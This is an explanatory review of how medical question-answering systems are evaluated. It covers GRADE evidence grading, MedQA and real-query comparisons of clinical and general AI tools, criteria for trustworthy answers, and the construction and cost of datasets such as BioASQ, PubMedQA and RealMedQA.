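# Datasets for testing whether medical question-answering systems can be trusted

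## Medical question answering and how evidence is graded

A medical question-answering (QA) system is software that answers clinical questions. It may draw on knowledge stored in a language model, on documents it retrieves, or on both. Clinicians use such systems to choose a test, a drug or a dose. Researchers measure the systems with datasets. The simplest datasets are lists of questions, each with a reference answer that researchers count as correct when they score a system. A clinician can learn from this score how often the system matched the reference answers, but not whether a particular answer rests on good research or fits her patient, unless the dataset's builders also recorded those things.

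### What clinicians ask

In primary care, clinicians have at least one question for every two patients. They pursue only half of these questions, partly because they lack time and partly because they believe some have no answer. When they do search, they usually spend less than three minutes. Kell, Marshall and colleagues (2021) took these figures from earlier studies of clinical practice in *What Would it Take to get Biomedical QA Systems into Practice?*

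It is less clear whether the pessimism about answers is justified. In *Clinical questions in primary care*, Viegas Dias, Jasmins and colleagues (2022) found too little evidence to refute it, so they collected 238 questions from 31 doctors in two practices to measure how many could be answered using online evidence-based resources. But clinicians rarely use such resources. Many use Google, which does not rank pages by the rigour of the research behind them, or ask a colleague, whose advice may be out of date or incomplete.

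AI tools now answer a large share of these questions. OpenEvidence, a company that runs a medical search engine and chatbot for clinicians, had 1.12 million verified US users by September 2026. By the company's own count, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*, they were sending over 40 million queries a month, or roughly 36 each. Most of their questions are about what to do next. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) sorted 620 questions that physicians asked OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026. Treatments and their toxicity formed the largest theme, followed by evaluation and management, then diagnosis and prognosis.

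Questions like these seldom have an answer that holds everywhere. Kell and colleagues give the example of choosing an antibiotic for a urinary tract infection. A system that replies "trimethoprim 200mg" may well be right, but the clinician cannot judge the reply without seeing its source. The best drug also depends on patient context, such as age and kidney function, and on locality, such as which drugs the local bacteria resist and which the pharmacy can supply. The patient may not need an antibiotic at all. Kell and colleagues drew up six criteria for trustworthy answers with such cases in mind.

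### Evidence-based medicine

The standard for judging a medical source comes from evidence-based medicine, which bases decisions about care on the best available research, the clinician's expertise and the patient's values. Its central tool is the systematic review. Reviewers fix a question and a method, search for all the research on that question, check each study for flaws and combine the results, where possible into one pooled estimate. Panels working for national bodies, professional societies or hospitals use the evidence to write clinical guidelines, which are recommendations for care. Systematic reviews and guidelines normally outrank a single study, which in turn outranks one expert's opinion.

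*Med-R2* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that applies that ordering directly to the documents it retrieves. The system assigns each document to one of nine levels of evidence, worth from 9 points at the top to 1 at the bottom. It multiplies these points by scores for how useful the document is and how well its type suits the question. When documents contradict each other, it discards the lower-ranked one.

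A source ranking orders documents by how reliable they are as a basis for an answer. Ranking by document type takes little work because the type is easy to recognise, but it is crude. It places a careless systematic review of four small trials above a large, careful trial. When documents conflict and the clinician sees only the highest-ranked one, they never learn that there was a conflict.

### GRADE

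The most widely used method for rating medical evidence is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers use it to rate the certainty of the evidence, meaning how confident they are in a finding. They rate each outcome separately, across all the studies that measured it, so the same review can report high certainty that a drug prevents strokes and low certainty about how often it causes bleeding.

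The starting level depends on study design. Randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, start at high. Observational studies, which compare treated and untreated people without assigning the treatment, start at low because the two groups may have differed from the outset.

Reviewers then look for reasons to lower the rating, by one level for a serious problem and usually two for a very serious one. There are five:

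- risk of bias: flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as patients who knew which treatment they had;
- inconsistency: results that differ between studies for no reason anyone can find;
- indirectness: patients, treatments or outcomes unlike the ones in the question;
- imprecision: too few patients, so that the estimate has a wide margin of error;
- publication bias: signs that studies with unwelcome results never appeared in print.

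A rating can also go up, mostly for observational studies. A large effect can raise it by one level if the treatment at least halves a risk, or by two if it cuts the risk to a fifth. A dose-response gradient, in which more treatment goes with a larger effect, can also raise the rating. So can an effect that the studies found even though the likely differences between the groups would have hidden it.

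The final level is high, moderate, low or very low. High means reviewers are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate. Moderate means the true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different. Low means there is a considerable chance of a substantial difference, and very low means reviewers expect one.

Suppose a review of eight randomised trials finds that a new drug eases back pain. The evidence starts at high certainty. The reviewers take off one level for risk of bias because the patients knew what they were taking and scored their own pain. They take off another for imprecision because the margin of error runs from a worthwhile benefit to almost none. The finding ends at low certainty, even though a ranking by document type would have put the review at the top.

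A guideline panel using GRADE rates the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of each recommendation, which it labels strong or weak (some panels say "conditional"). To decide the strength, the panel weighs certainty alongside factors such as the balance of benefit and harm, how much patients differ in what they value, and cost. For example, if a patient on the blood thinner warfarin bleeds into the brain, a panel may strongly recommend reversing the drug despite low-certainty evidence, because the alternative is so dangerous. When high-certainty evidence shows a small benefit but the treatment has an unpleasant side effect, the panel may issue only a weak recommendation, since sensible patients will choose differently. A dataset whose reference answer is just "yes, recommended" omits both ratings.

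### How a dataset scores a system

For multiple-choice questions, a program computes accuracy, the percentage of questions for which the system picked the option marked correct. Free-text answers need a judge. Some datasets supply a checklist, or rubric, for each question. Each rubric criterion is a single statement about the answer, which the judge marks as met or not met. In other studies, physicians rate each answer on a scale or choose the better of two answers. The judge can also be another language model, which is far cheaper than a physician.

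All of this depends on people agreeing about what a good answer is. The usual check is inter-rater agreement, which measures how often independent judges give the same label. A raw percentage flatters the judges, because two people who label at random will agree part of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between two raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two physicians each judge whether 100 answers are safe, and they agree on 80. Each says "yes" 70% of the time. If their judgements were independent, both would say yes on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the answers and no on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52, which means the physicians achieved roughly half of the possible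 agreement beyond chance.

In practice the gap between the two figures can be much wider. Feng and colleagues asked physicians to compare pairs of answers on a five-point scale, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and counted two physicians as agreeing if their ratings were within one point of each other. The physicians agreed 74% to 77% of the time. But two people choosing at random among all five points would agree 52% of the time by this measure, and two choosing at random among only the middle three would agree 78% of the time. Weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the five qualities judged. For the fifth, how easy an answer is to verify, it was 0.09. Feng and colleagues call the range from 0.23 to 0.38 "moderate to high", but by the usual convention it is only fair, and 0.09 is barely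 better than chance.

### A perfect score on the licensing exam

MedQA was the standard test for years. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) introduced it, with 12,723 questions in English and more in Chinese, taken from professional medical board exams. The best method tested in that paper answered 36.7% of the English test questions correctly. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024) reported that Google's Med-Gemini scored 91.1% on the 1,273 four-option English test questions. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin model became the first to score 100%, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

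TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. Those three scores amount to two, five and six mistakes, respectively.

Some of the reference answers are doubtful. Google's researchers had at least three US physicians re-examine every question in the 1,273-question test set. They estimated that 2.9% of the questions probably had a wrong answer marked as correct, 3.8% lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a lab result, and another 0.7% had more than one defensible answer. If the 660 questions contained wrong answers at the same rate, there would be about 19 of them, several times the number of mistakes that separate the four models. A perfect score would then mean that Darwin had reproduced the errors. If somebody had cleaned the questions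 first, the score is more meaningful, but differences of two to six questions are still weak evidence of which model a doctor should use. Most doctors also can't use Darwin, which is a research preview for institutional partners and researchers.

Even a flawless exam would leave out most of what a clinician needs to know. MedQA questions come without sources, so the score cannot show whether the system relied on a guideline or an old editorial. Each question has one correct option wherever the reader practises, so the test does not account for locality. There is also no way to abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, so a system that admits it does not know scores nothing, while one that guesses blindly among four options gets a quarter right on average. OpenEvidence itself qualified the result, noting that the benchmarks test a model working alone, whereas clinicians use these tools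 to aid their own judgement.

### Two comparisons on real questions, with opposite results

The obvious remedy is to test systems on actual questions from doctors. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health did this in a study published in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June 2026, comparing two specialised clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. *Medicine*, Dennstädt's news report for the German outlet heise, describes the design. The systems answered 500 MedQA questions, 500 tasks from HealthBench (a test that scores free-text answers against physicians' criteria) and 100 anonymised queries that doctors had typed into the hospital's GPT system during their work. For the real queries, the team added Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results. Without knowing which system had written each answer, twelve US physicians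 rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4. Three of them judged each answer, for a total of 1,800 evaluations.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
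| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models beat the clinical tools in all three rounds, and on the real queries the clinical tools did no better than a search engine's summary. The general models led on most individual questions as well as on average, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The physicians found no statistically significant difference in safety. The table also gives another reason to distrust exam scores, since Claude and OpenEvidence are 0.6 points apart on MedQA (three questions out of 500) but more than 14 points apart on HealthBench.

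UpToDate refused to answer 19% of the real queries, compared with 1% to 3% for the general models. The higher rate could be good or bad, depending on how many of those queries had a supportable answer, which a list of queries alone doesn't show.

Both companies criticized the study, and some of their objections have merit. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the team added the real queries after peer reviewers pointed out that general models may have seen the MedQA and HealthBench answers in training. UpToDate complained that the sample was small and the study impossible to reproduce, and the team had indeed released only sample questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, thought the physicians' ratings would favour the more fluent and conversational models. OpenEvidence alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying the researchers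 had earlier sought access to its system for a competing product. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

Feng and colleagues then found the opposite. Their 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to the 620 OpenEvidence questions, each in their own specialty, and preferred OpenEvidence to Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on all five qualities. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points. The lead was widest on source quality, at 38.8 points, although the physicians in the main analysis saw the answers without their citations. A smaller group who did see the citations gave similar results. This study also had an interested party, since OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians. Of the 12,000 physicians it emailed, 1.2% completed the evaluation.

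Feng and colleagues suggest several causes for the conflicting results, including the source of the questions. NYU's questions came from users of a general chatbot and theirs came from users of OpenEvidence, and in each study the kind of tool that supplied the questions did better. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the physicians in Feng and colleagues' study also preferred OpenEvidence on 187 questions from HealthBench, by 14.1 points on accuracy. In the NYU study, OpenEvidence had trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro on HealthBench by almost 17 points. OpenEvidence may have improved between the two tests. The grading also changed. NYU used a panel of three AI models to score each answer, while Feng and colleagues had specialists choose between two answers.

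## The 2021 criteria for trustworthy answers and the dataset they call for

Both of those comparisons relied mostly on physicians' opinions of finished answers. In 2021, Kell and colleagues instead asked what an answer must contain before a clinician can safely act on it. Their position paper reports no experiments. It covers questions that published research can answer, such as which treatment to offer, but not questions about what is in an individual patient's notes.

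### The six criteria

1. Reliable sources. The answer should come from rigorous guidelines or systematic reviews, not from whichever article best matches the question. A system that treats all studies as equally reliable is much less useful.
2. Guidance. Many clinical questions begin "Should I...?", so the answer should suggest an action and say who recommends it. Kell and colleagues think a bare "yes" or a drug name sounds too absolute, whereas "review X suggests the following" invites the clinician to think about how to apply it.
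3. Fit to the setting. The answer should allow for the drugs, equipment and money the clinician has, for local antibiotic resistance, and for regional differences in best practice.
4. Rationale. The clinician needs enough text to check the answer against its source. Kell and colleagues prefer passages copied from the source to paraphrases, which may not be faithful to it.
5. Handling of conflict. Better evidence should come first. If equally relevant and reliable sources disagree, the system should report the disagreement and not pick a side.
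6. Communication of uncertainty. The system should state its doubts and, where appropriate, abstain because the evidence is absent, weak or contradictory. For example, it should say so when a search finds no relevant studies of speech therapy for slurred speech after a brain injury.

The advice to abstain when evidence is weak should be applied with care. With the warfarin patient who bleeds into the brain, for example, a system that abstained would withhold advice the clinician urgently needs. The qualifier "where appropriate" allows for such cases but gives no way to identify them.

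*Trustworthy Medical Question Answering* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, uses factuality, robustness, fairness, safety, explainability and calibration (whether a system's confidence matches how often it is right). Unlike the 2021 criteria, this list includes fairness and robustness but leaves out fit to the setting.

### From criteria to fields

Kell and colleagues call for a dataset that contains answers and rationales from trusted sources, rankings by evidence quality, information about the locality and the patient, real conflicting answers, and questions that lack answers. They don't specify a format, but most of it can be inferred from the criteria.

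| Criterion | What the dataset must record | What a tester can then check |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | Type and date of each source, with a source ranking or evidence certainty | Did the system use the best source available? |
| Guidance | A reference answer that recommends an action, with its conditions and strength | Did it recommend the right action for the right patients? |
| Fit to the setting | Where the source applies, where the clinician works, and what is available there | Does the answer change when the place does? |
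| Rationale | The passage that supports the answer | Does the cited passage support what the system wrote? |
| Handling of conflict | The conclusion of every relevant source, and where they disagree | Did it report the disagreement? |
| Communication of uncertainty | How sure the answer is and, for an unanswerable question, why it has no answer | Did it abstain when it should, and only then? |

Their sentence doesn't quite match their six criteria. It doesn't require guidance, so a dataset could contain every item on the list and still have "yes" as its reference answer. It does include patient context, which comes from the paper's urinary infection example, but none of the criteria is about the individual patient. In the table, patient context belongs with the conditions attached to a recommendation.

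### Bone scans for men with prostate cancer

GnRH analogues treat prostate cancer by lowering testosterone, but long-term use can thin the bones. In one of the paper's two worked examples, a clinician in Nottingham asks whether men who take these drugs long term should have regular DEXA scans, which measure bone density with low-dose X-rays. The closest match is a guideline from a hospital in Wirral, in another part of England. In the mocked-up reply, the system reports that it found no relevant local or national guideline, then names and quotes the Wirral one. The clinician must then decide whether that guideline applies in Nottingham, where scans may be harder to get.

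To turn this into a test question, a dataset builder would record both locations, the reason for doubt, and the Wirral passage as the rationale. The builder would also need a second version in which the clinician works in Wirral and the answer needs no caveat. Otherwise, a system could get full marks by adding "this may not apply in your area" to every answer.

The dataset needs to record which local fact matters, as well as the names of the two places. The drug presumably thins bones just as much in Nottingham as in Wirral, so the medical reasoning carries over, but access to a scanner may differ. Unless the relevant fact is recorded, nobody can tell whether the system's caveat is useful or just cautious. The record also needs a date, because "no national guideline" stops being true once somebody publishes one.

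Even the type of source is easy to get wrong. Kell and colleagues call the Wirral document a systematic review when they assess the mocked-up reply, but it is a hospital guideline. The guideline might be based on a thorough search of the research or on the views of a few local specialists, and ranking sources by document type would not distinguish between these two cases.

### Spinal manipulation for headache

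In the other example, a clinician asks, "Should spinal manipulations be used to treat headaches?" The ideal system finds three systematic reviews, all from 2011, reports that they contradict each other and gives no recommendation. It links to all three and provides a button that opens the conflicting passages.

| Document | Headaches covered in the passage | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline on chiropractic treatment | Migraine, cervicogenic (arising from the neck) and tension-type | Chiropractic care improves migraine and cervicogenic headache; evidence on manipulation alone for tension-type headache is equivocal |
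| Review of manual therapies | Migraine | No firm conclusion without well-conducted trials |
| Review of spinal manipulation | Cervicogenic | Mixed results; the only trial that accounted for placebo effects was not positive |

The passages come from two systematic reviews and a guideline, so they don't show a three-way conflict between reviews. The two reviews cover different types of headache, and both find the evidence inconclusive. The guideline disagrees with one review about migraine and with the other about cervicogenic headache. Only the guideline addresses tension-type headache, and it reaches no conclusion. A useful reply would therefore discuss each type of headache separately or ask which one the patient has. A dataset that only labelled this question "conflicting" would miss these differences, so it also needs to record which patients and treatments each source covers.

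The reference answer is also open to some doubt. The mocked-up system abstains because the three sources are supposedly about equally reliable. Elsewhere in the paper, Kell and colleagues suggest that an ideal system would assess the quality of all three and present the most rigorous first. If the two reviews were more rigorous than the guideline, the right answer would be "the evidence is inconclusive", which is more helpful than "the sources disagree". So someone has to appraise the three documents before anyone can score a system on this question.

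### Nine datasets and systems

Kell and colleagues then assessed five datasets and four systems against their criteria. They mocked up a web page with a typical answer for each and judged it themselves. According to their table, eight of the nine offered a rationale, five offered guidance and four used reliable sources. None met the criteria on setting, conflict or uncertainty.

The paper is inconsistent about MEDIQA-AnS, a dataset of simplified answers to patients' health questions. According to the text, it meets only the rationale criterion, but according to the table, it meets the criteria on sources and guidance and fails the one on rationale. If the text is right, the counts become nine, four and three, and the three zeros don't change.

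The assessment was generous in places. It passed a system called MEANS on rationale, although the system showed an extract without naming its source. The two highest-scoring datasets, MEDIQA-QA and LiveQA-Medical, clearly met three criteria, but both were made for patients and take their answers from MedlinePlus, a consumer health website. They suit clinicians poorly because patients need simpler answers than doctors do.

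### BioASQ

BioASQ is an annual competition that began in 2012, and its dataset is one of the most widely used in the field. *BioASQ-QA* (Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues, 2023) describes how the organisers build it. A biomedical expert writes a question in English, searches PubMed (the main index of medical research) and selects enough articles to answer it. The expert marks every relevant passage, then writes an "exact" answer and an "ideal" one. The exact answer is yes or no, a name or a list of names, and the ideal answer is a paragraph for other experts in the same field. Some questions have only an ideal answer.

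This gives BioASQ good rationales, and rationale is the only criterion it met in the 2021 assessment. But the record has no field for study design, evidence certainty, locality or patient context. Many questions are about laboratory science, such as "Which are the Raf kinase inhibitors?" Since 2016 the organisers have used only abstracts, so even an expert appraising a trial would have little information to judge it by.

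The experts also leave out the hardest questions when building the dataset. They avoid controversial questions and those without clear answers in the literature, and they discard any question they still can't answer adequately after several searches. A system trained on the dataset therefore gets no examples of questions where it should abstain.

Krithara and colleagues also report that, during the first six years, the organisers gave some questions to a second expert. The two experts chose quite different articles and passages, with an average overlap score below 50%, yet they wrote very similar answers. If a dataset scores sources against only one expert's list, a system can lose marks for citing equally good ones. BioASQ reduces this problem by having experts review what the competing systems find and add anything relevant to the record.

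The dataset has since grown to 5,729 training questions, with 280 new test questions (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of BioASQ 2026*). When the organisers supplied the relevant material, the best system in each of the four test batches got every yes/no question right. There were only 65 such questions, but they no longer separate the leading systems. Questions that ask for a name or a list remain harder. The best scores for lists ranged from 0.36 to 0.65 out of 1.

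A newer part of the competition, Synergy, comes closer to what Kell and colleagues wanted. Experts ask about developing topics without knowing whether an answer exists yet. Systems send them articles over four rounds, and the experts mark each question "ready to answer" once the evidence is sufficient. In 2026, none of the 63 questions was ready in the first round, and 61 were by the end. The organisers therefore record when the articles found so far don't provide enough evidence. But they score answers only for questions that are ready, so a system gets no credit for correctly replying "not yet" to the others.

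### PubMedQA

Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019), in *PubMedQA*, found a source of questions that took less work. Many research papers have a question as their title, and the conclusion of the abstract usually answers it. They used the title as the question, the conclusion as a "long answer" and the rest of the abstract as the evidence. The system reads the question and the evidence, then replies yes, no or maybe.

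Two medical students, only one of whom could read the conclusion, labelled 1,000 of these questions. They discussed any disagreement and dropped the question if they couldn't settle it. The labels are 55.2% yes, 33.8% no and 11.0% maybe. Another 61,200 questions have no label. A program generated a further 211,300 by turning titles that were statements into questions, and the answer to 92.8% of those is yes.

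Their main example is the question of whether taking statins before heart bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. The abstract describes patients who had the operation at one hospital between 2004 and 2007. Atrial fibrillation occurred in 16% of those on statins and 33% of the others. This looks like an observational study, so under GRADE the evidence would start at low certainty. The researchers concluded that statins "seem" to reduce atrial fibrillation, but the dataset's label is "yes", which omits their uncertainty. The dataset also doesn't indicate whether other studies agree.

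Kell and colleagues credited PubMedQA only with providing a rationale. Each question comes with one abstract, so a system can't learn to compare sources or notice conflicts between them. They described its answers as only yes or no, which overlooks the "maybe" label. That label conveys some uncertainty, but only about a single paper's conclusion. A question can be labeled "maybe" even though later trials have settled it, or "yes" even though they have refuted that answer.

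### A review of 79 studies

The 2021 assessment was small and informal. In *Question answering systems for health professionals at the point of care*, Kell, Roberts and colleagues (2024) followed it with a systematic review of 79 studies published up to February 2023. Two reviewers judged whether each study met the six criteria completely, partially or not at all.

Their definitions make the criteria easier to apply. A system that searches all of PubMed partially meets the source criterion, because PubMed contains both randomised trials and opinion pieces. To get a full mark for handling conflicts, a system must tell the clinician about them. One that detects a conflict and chooses the likelier source without saying so gets a partial mark, as would Med-R2, which discards the lower-ranked of two contradictory documents.

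Only eight studies fully met any criterion. Five systems used reliable sources, two gave proper rationales, and one both resolved conflicts and communicated uncertainty. That last system may not have deserved full marks. It settled conflicts by majority vote, which counts every paper equally, so three poor studies could outvote one large trial. The review is also inconsistent about uncertainty. According to its abstract, no system communicated confidence in its answers or sources.

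The reviewers judged 85% of the systems to be at high risk of bias, mostly because of the questions used to build and test them. Many were unrealistically simple, and most were hypothetical. Kell and colleagues found that only five studies used questions clinicians had asked during consultations, and only seven had users evaluate the system. The review also found two studies in which ranking articles by strength of evidence improved the accuracy of the results.

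The search ended just as chatbots were becoming popular, so these figures describe an older generation of software. Today's clinical tools routinely answer in paragraphs with citations. The complaint about the questions is less dated, because researchers still use BioASQ and PubMedQA.

### Whether the criteria lead to appropriate trust

Kell and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that their criteria needed empirical testing, but much of the case for them still rests on argument. For example, *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering* (2026) presents a system that traces each fact to a guideline passage and marks the less reliable evidence, but only suggests that traceability "may be important for clinical adoption". Adoption is also the wrong goal if clinicians come to trust incorrect answers as readily as correct ones.

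The most direct test so far concerns rationales. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a system that cites its sources, and judged whether each cited passage supported it. They could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

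Physicians were much more likely to follow CORA when they judged that a citation supported its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong:

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept their own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

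When CORA was wrong but its citations looked convincing, physicians gave up a correct answer about two times in three, though this is based on only 23 decisions. The physicians also judged the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who found the answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. Nobody saw the answers without citations, so the study can't show that the citations caused the switch. It also tested only part of what Kell and colleagues had in mind, because the physicians saw the passages without the names of the guidelines or textbooks they came from. A clinician who knew that a passage came from a national guideline might trust it more, whether or not it supported the answer.

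There is less evidence on the other criteria, and it comes from different kinds of software. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), experts viewed blood cell images with a model's prediction and uncertainty score, and still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists and obstetricians became significantly more confident when they used a system that explained its predictions, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate.

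A dataset for testing trust therefore needs more than good answers with good rationales. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with supporting evidence, evidence that only matches the topic, contradicting evidence, or no evidence. To run it, researchers would need deliberately wrong answers and a label on every passage for whether it supports the answer or is only about the same disease.

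## RealMedQA: questions matched to national guideline recommendations

Three years after the position paper, some of the same researchers built *RealMedQA* (2024), a small pilot dataset, to fill part of the gap. Kell, Roberts and colleagues took the answers from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the UK's official source of clinical guidelines. Medical students and a language model wrote questions to fit those answers. The people who checked the question-answer pairs gave top marks to only 230. But the paper also reports how many pairs fell short, how often the checkers disagreed and what each good pair cost, which is useful to anyone planning a larger dataset.

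### Writing questions backwards

Kell and colleagues started with answers and wrote the questions they would settle, the reverse of how a clinician looks for information. They borrowed the approach from SQuAD, a general-purpose dataset for which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles. Other dataset builders collect questions that people have typed into search engines. According to *Sequence tagging for biomedical extractive question answering*, researchers often call these questions "naturally posed" to distinguish them from questions that annotators make up.

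Writing questions from existing recommendations saves a lot of effort, because NICE's committees have already searched and appraised the research. Every question also comes with a reference answer from a reliable source. But the dataset leaves out any problem that no recommendation covers, however often doctors wonder about it. The question writers have also just read the answer, so they may borrow its wording or ask something that only makes sense to someone who has seen it.

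### From recommendation to checked pair

Kell and colleagues downloaded all 12,543 items available through NICE's data feed for outside developers. They kept the 7,385 under "Conditions and diseases" because they wanted guidance on care, not administration. The paper calls these items guidelines, but NICE has published only a few hundred full guidelines, so the figures presumably count smaller pieces. They then extracted the individual recommendations.

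Six UK medical students, from first-years to newly qualified doctors, wrote up to five questions for each recommendation. They were asked to write questions a doctor might ask in practice and to avoid comprehension questions, such as who should belong to a specialist heart failure team. They produced 1,150 question-recommendation pairs. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was given the same instructions but asked for 20 questions per recommendation, and it produced 100,325 pairs.

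Four of the students then checked 1,200 pairs, 800 from students and 400 from the model. They didn't know which were which, and nobody checked their own questions. They rated whether each question looked like one a doctor would ask and whether the recommendation answered it, choosing "completely", "partially" or "not at all" for each. Kell and colleagues call a pair "ideal" if it got "completely" on both.

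### Four out of five pairs fell short

Only 230 of the 1,200 pairs (19%) were ideal, and 243 got "not at all" on both ratings. The students' questions formed ideal pairs more often than the model's, with 178 out of 800 (22%) against 52 out of 400 (13%).

The checkers gave "completely" to 639 pairs on one rating and to only 295 on the other, but the table's heading leaves it unclear which is which. So a reader can't tell whether most pairs failed because doctors wouldn't ask the question or because the recommendation didn't answer it.

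Two checkers also rated the same 100 pairs, 50 from each source, so that Kell and colleagues could measure their agreement using Cohen's kappa. They calculated kappa once with all three options and once with "partially" and "not at all" merged.

| Questions written by | Options | Kappa, plausible | Kappa, answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Three | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Students | Two | 0.85 | 0.37 |
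| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Three | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Two | 0.59 | 0.22 |

Each row has only 50 pairs, so a gap like that between 0.30 and 0.24 means little. The gap between the two columns is much larger and appears in every row.

Kell and colleagues attribute the low agreement to a lack of clarity about what counts as "completely" answered, and one of their training examples illustrates the problem. The recommendation is to offer an ACE inhibitor and a beta-blocker to people who have heart failure with reduced ejection fraction (the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat). The first sample question is "What treatment should I use for heart failure?" One checker could reasonably say that the recommendation answers this completely, since it names the treatment. Another could say "partially", because many people with heart failure have a normal ejection fraction and the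 recommendation doesn't apply to them. A further sample question asks which drug to start first, and the recommendation's only answer is to use clinical judgement.

Newer evidence supports this explanation. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records*, Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026) had a model write questions about hospital patients' notes, and two physicians reviewed each one. The physicians disagreed on 116 entries about whether the answer was complete, but on only 32 about whether it was relevant. The researchers examined 50 of the disagreements about answers and found that most were about how much detail each physician preferred. They also looked for other ways to read 100 of the questions, and for 87 of these, physicians accepted at least one narrower reading with its own correct answer.

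Plausibility is easier to agree on because the checkers only have to compare a question with their idea of what doctors ask. But the checkers were students, some of whom had barely begun medical school. They all used the same instruction sheet, which Kell and colleagues explained in several meetings. Their high agreement shows that they had learned the same idea, which may or may not match what doctors ask.

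### What a good pair cost

The students' wages came to $2,930, or $2.55 per pair. The model's 100,325 pairs cost $14 in total. Checking cost an estimated $1.21 per pair, whether a student or the model had written it. Dividing the cost per pair by the yield gives the cost of an ideal pair.

| | Students | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, per pair | $2.55 | $0.00014 |
| Checking, per pair | $1.21 | $1.21 |
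| Yield of ideal pairs | 22.25% | 13.0% |
| Total cost per ideal pair | $16.90 | $9.31 |
| Checking cost per ideal pair | $5.44 | $9.31 |

Kell and colleagues round the totals to $17 and $9. The paper's discussion gives a cost of $12 and a yield gap of 7.4%, but neither cost is near $12, and the gap in the tables is 9.25 percentage points. The paper also gives the model's writing cost as a tenth of the true figure, but this doesn't affect the totals.

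Checking accounts for nearly all the cost of the model's questions, so a cheaper model would save almost nothing, while one that doubled the yield would halve the cost of each ideal question. GPT-3.5 Turbo would have stayed cheaper than the students at any yield above about 7%. If the 13% yield held across all its questions, around 13,000 of them would be ideal, and finding them would cost about $121,000.

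These figures assume one check per pair, which is hard to justify when two checkers agree so poorly on "answered". If two people checked every pair and the yields stayed the same, an ideal pair would cost $22.33 from the students and $18.62 from the model. With three checks, both would cost about $28. The yields would probably fall too, since some pairs that satisfied one checker wouldn't satisfy the next.

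### Fewer shared words

Kell and colleagues then tested how hard it was for software to match the 230 ideal questions to their recommendations. For comparison, they ran the test on an equal number of questions and abstracts from BioASQ. One method, BM25, ranks texts by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. The others use small language models to turn each text into a list of numbers and rank texts by how similar their numbers are to the question's, so they can match a question to an answer that uses different words. The main measure was recall@k, the share of correct answers that appear among the top k results.

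On BioASQ, BM25 beat Contriever, the best of the language models, when only the first few results were counted, but Contriever caught up when more results were counted. On RealMedQA, Contriever beat BM25 however many results were counted. Both did worse on RealMedQA than on BioASQ. The other models had lower recall than BM25 on both datasets, but they did better on RealMedQA than on BioASQ.

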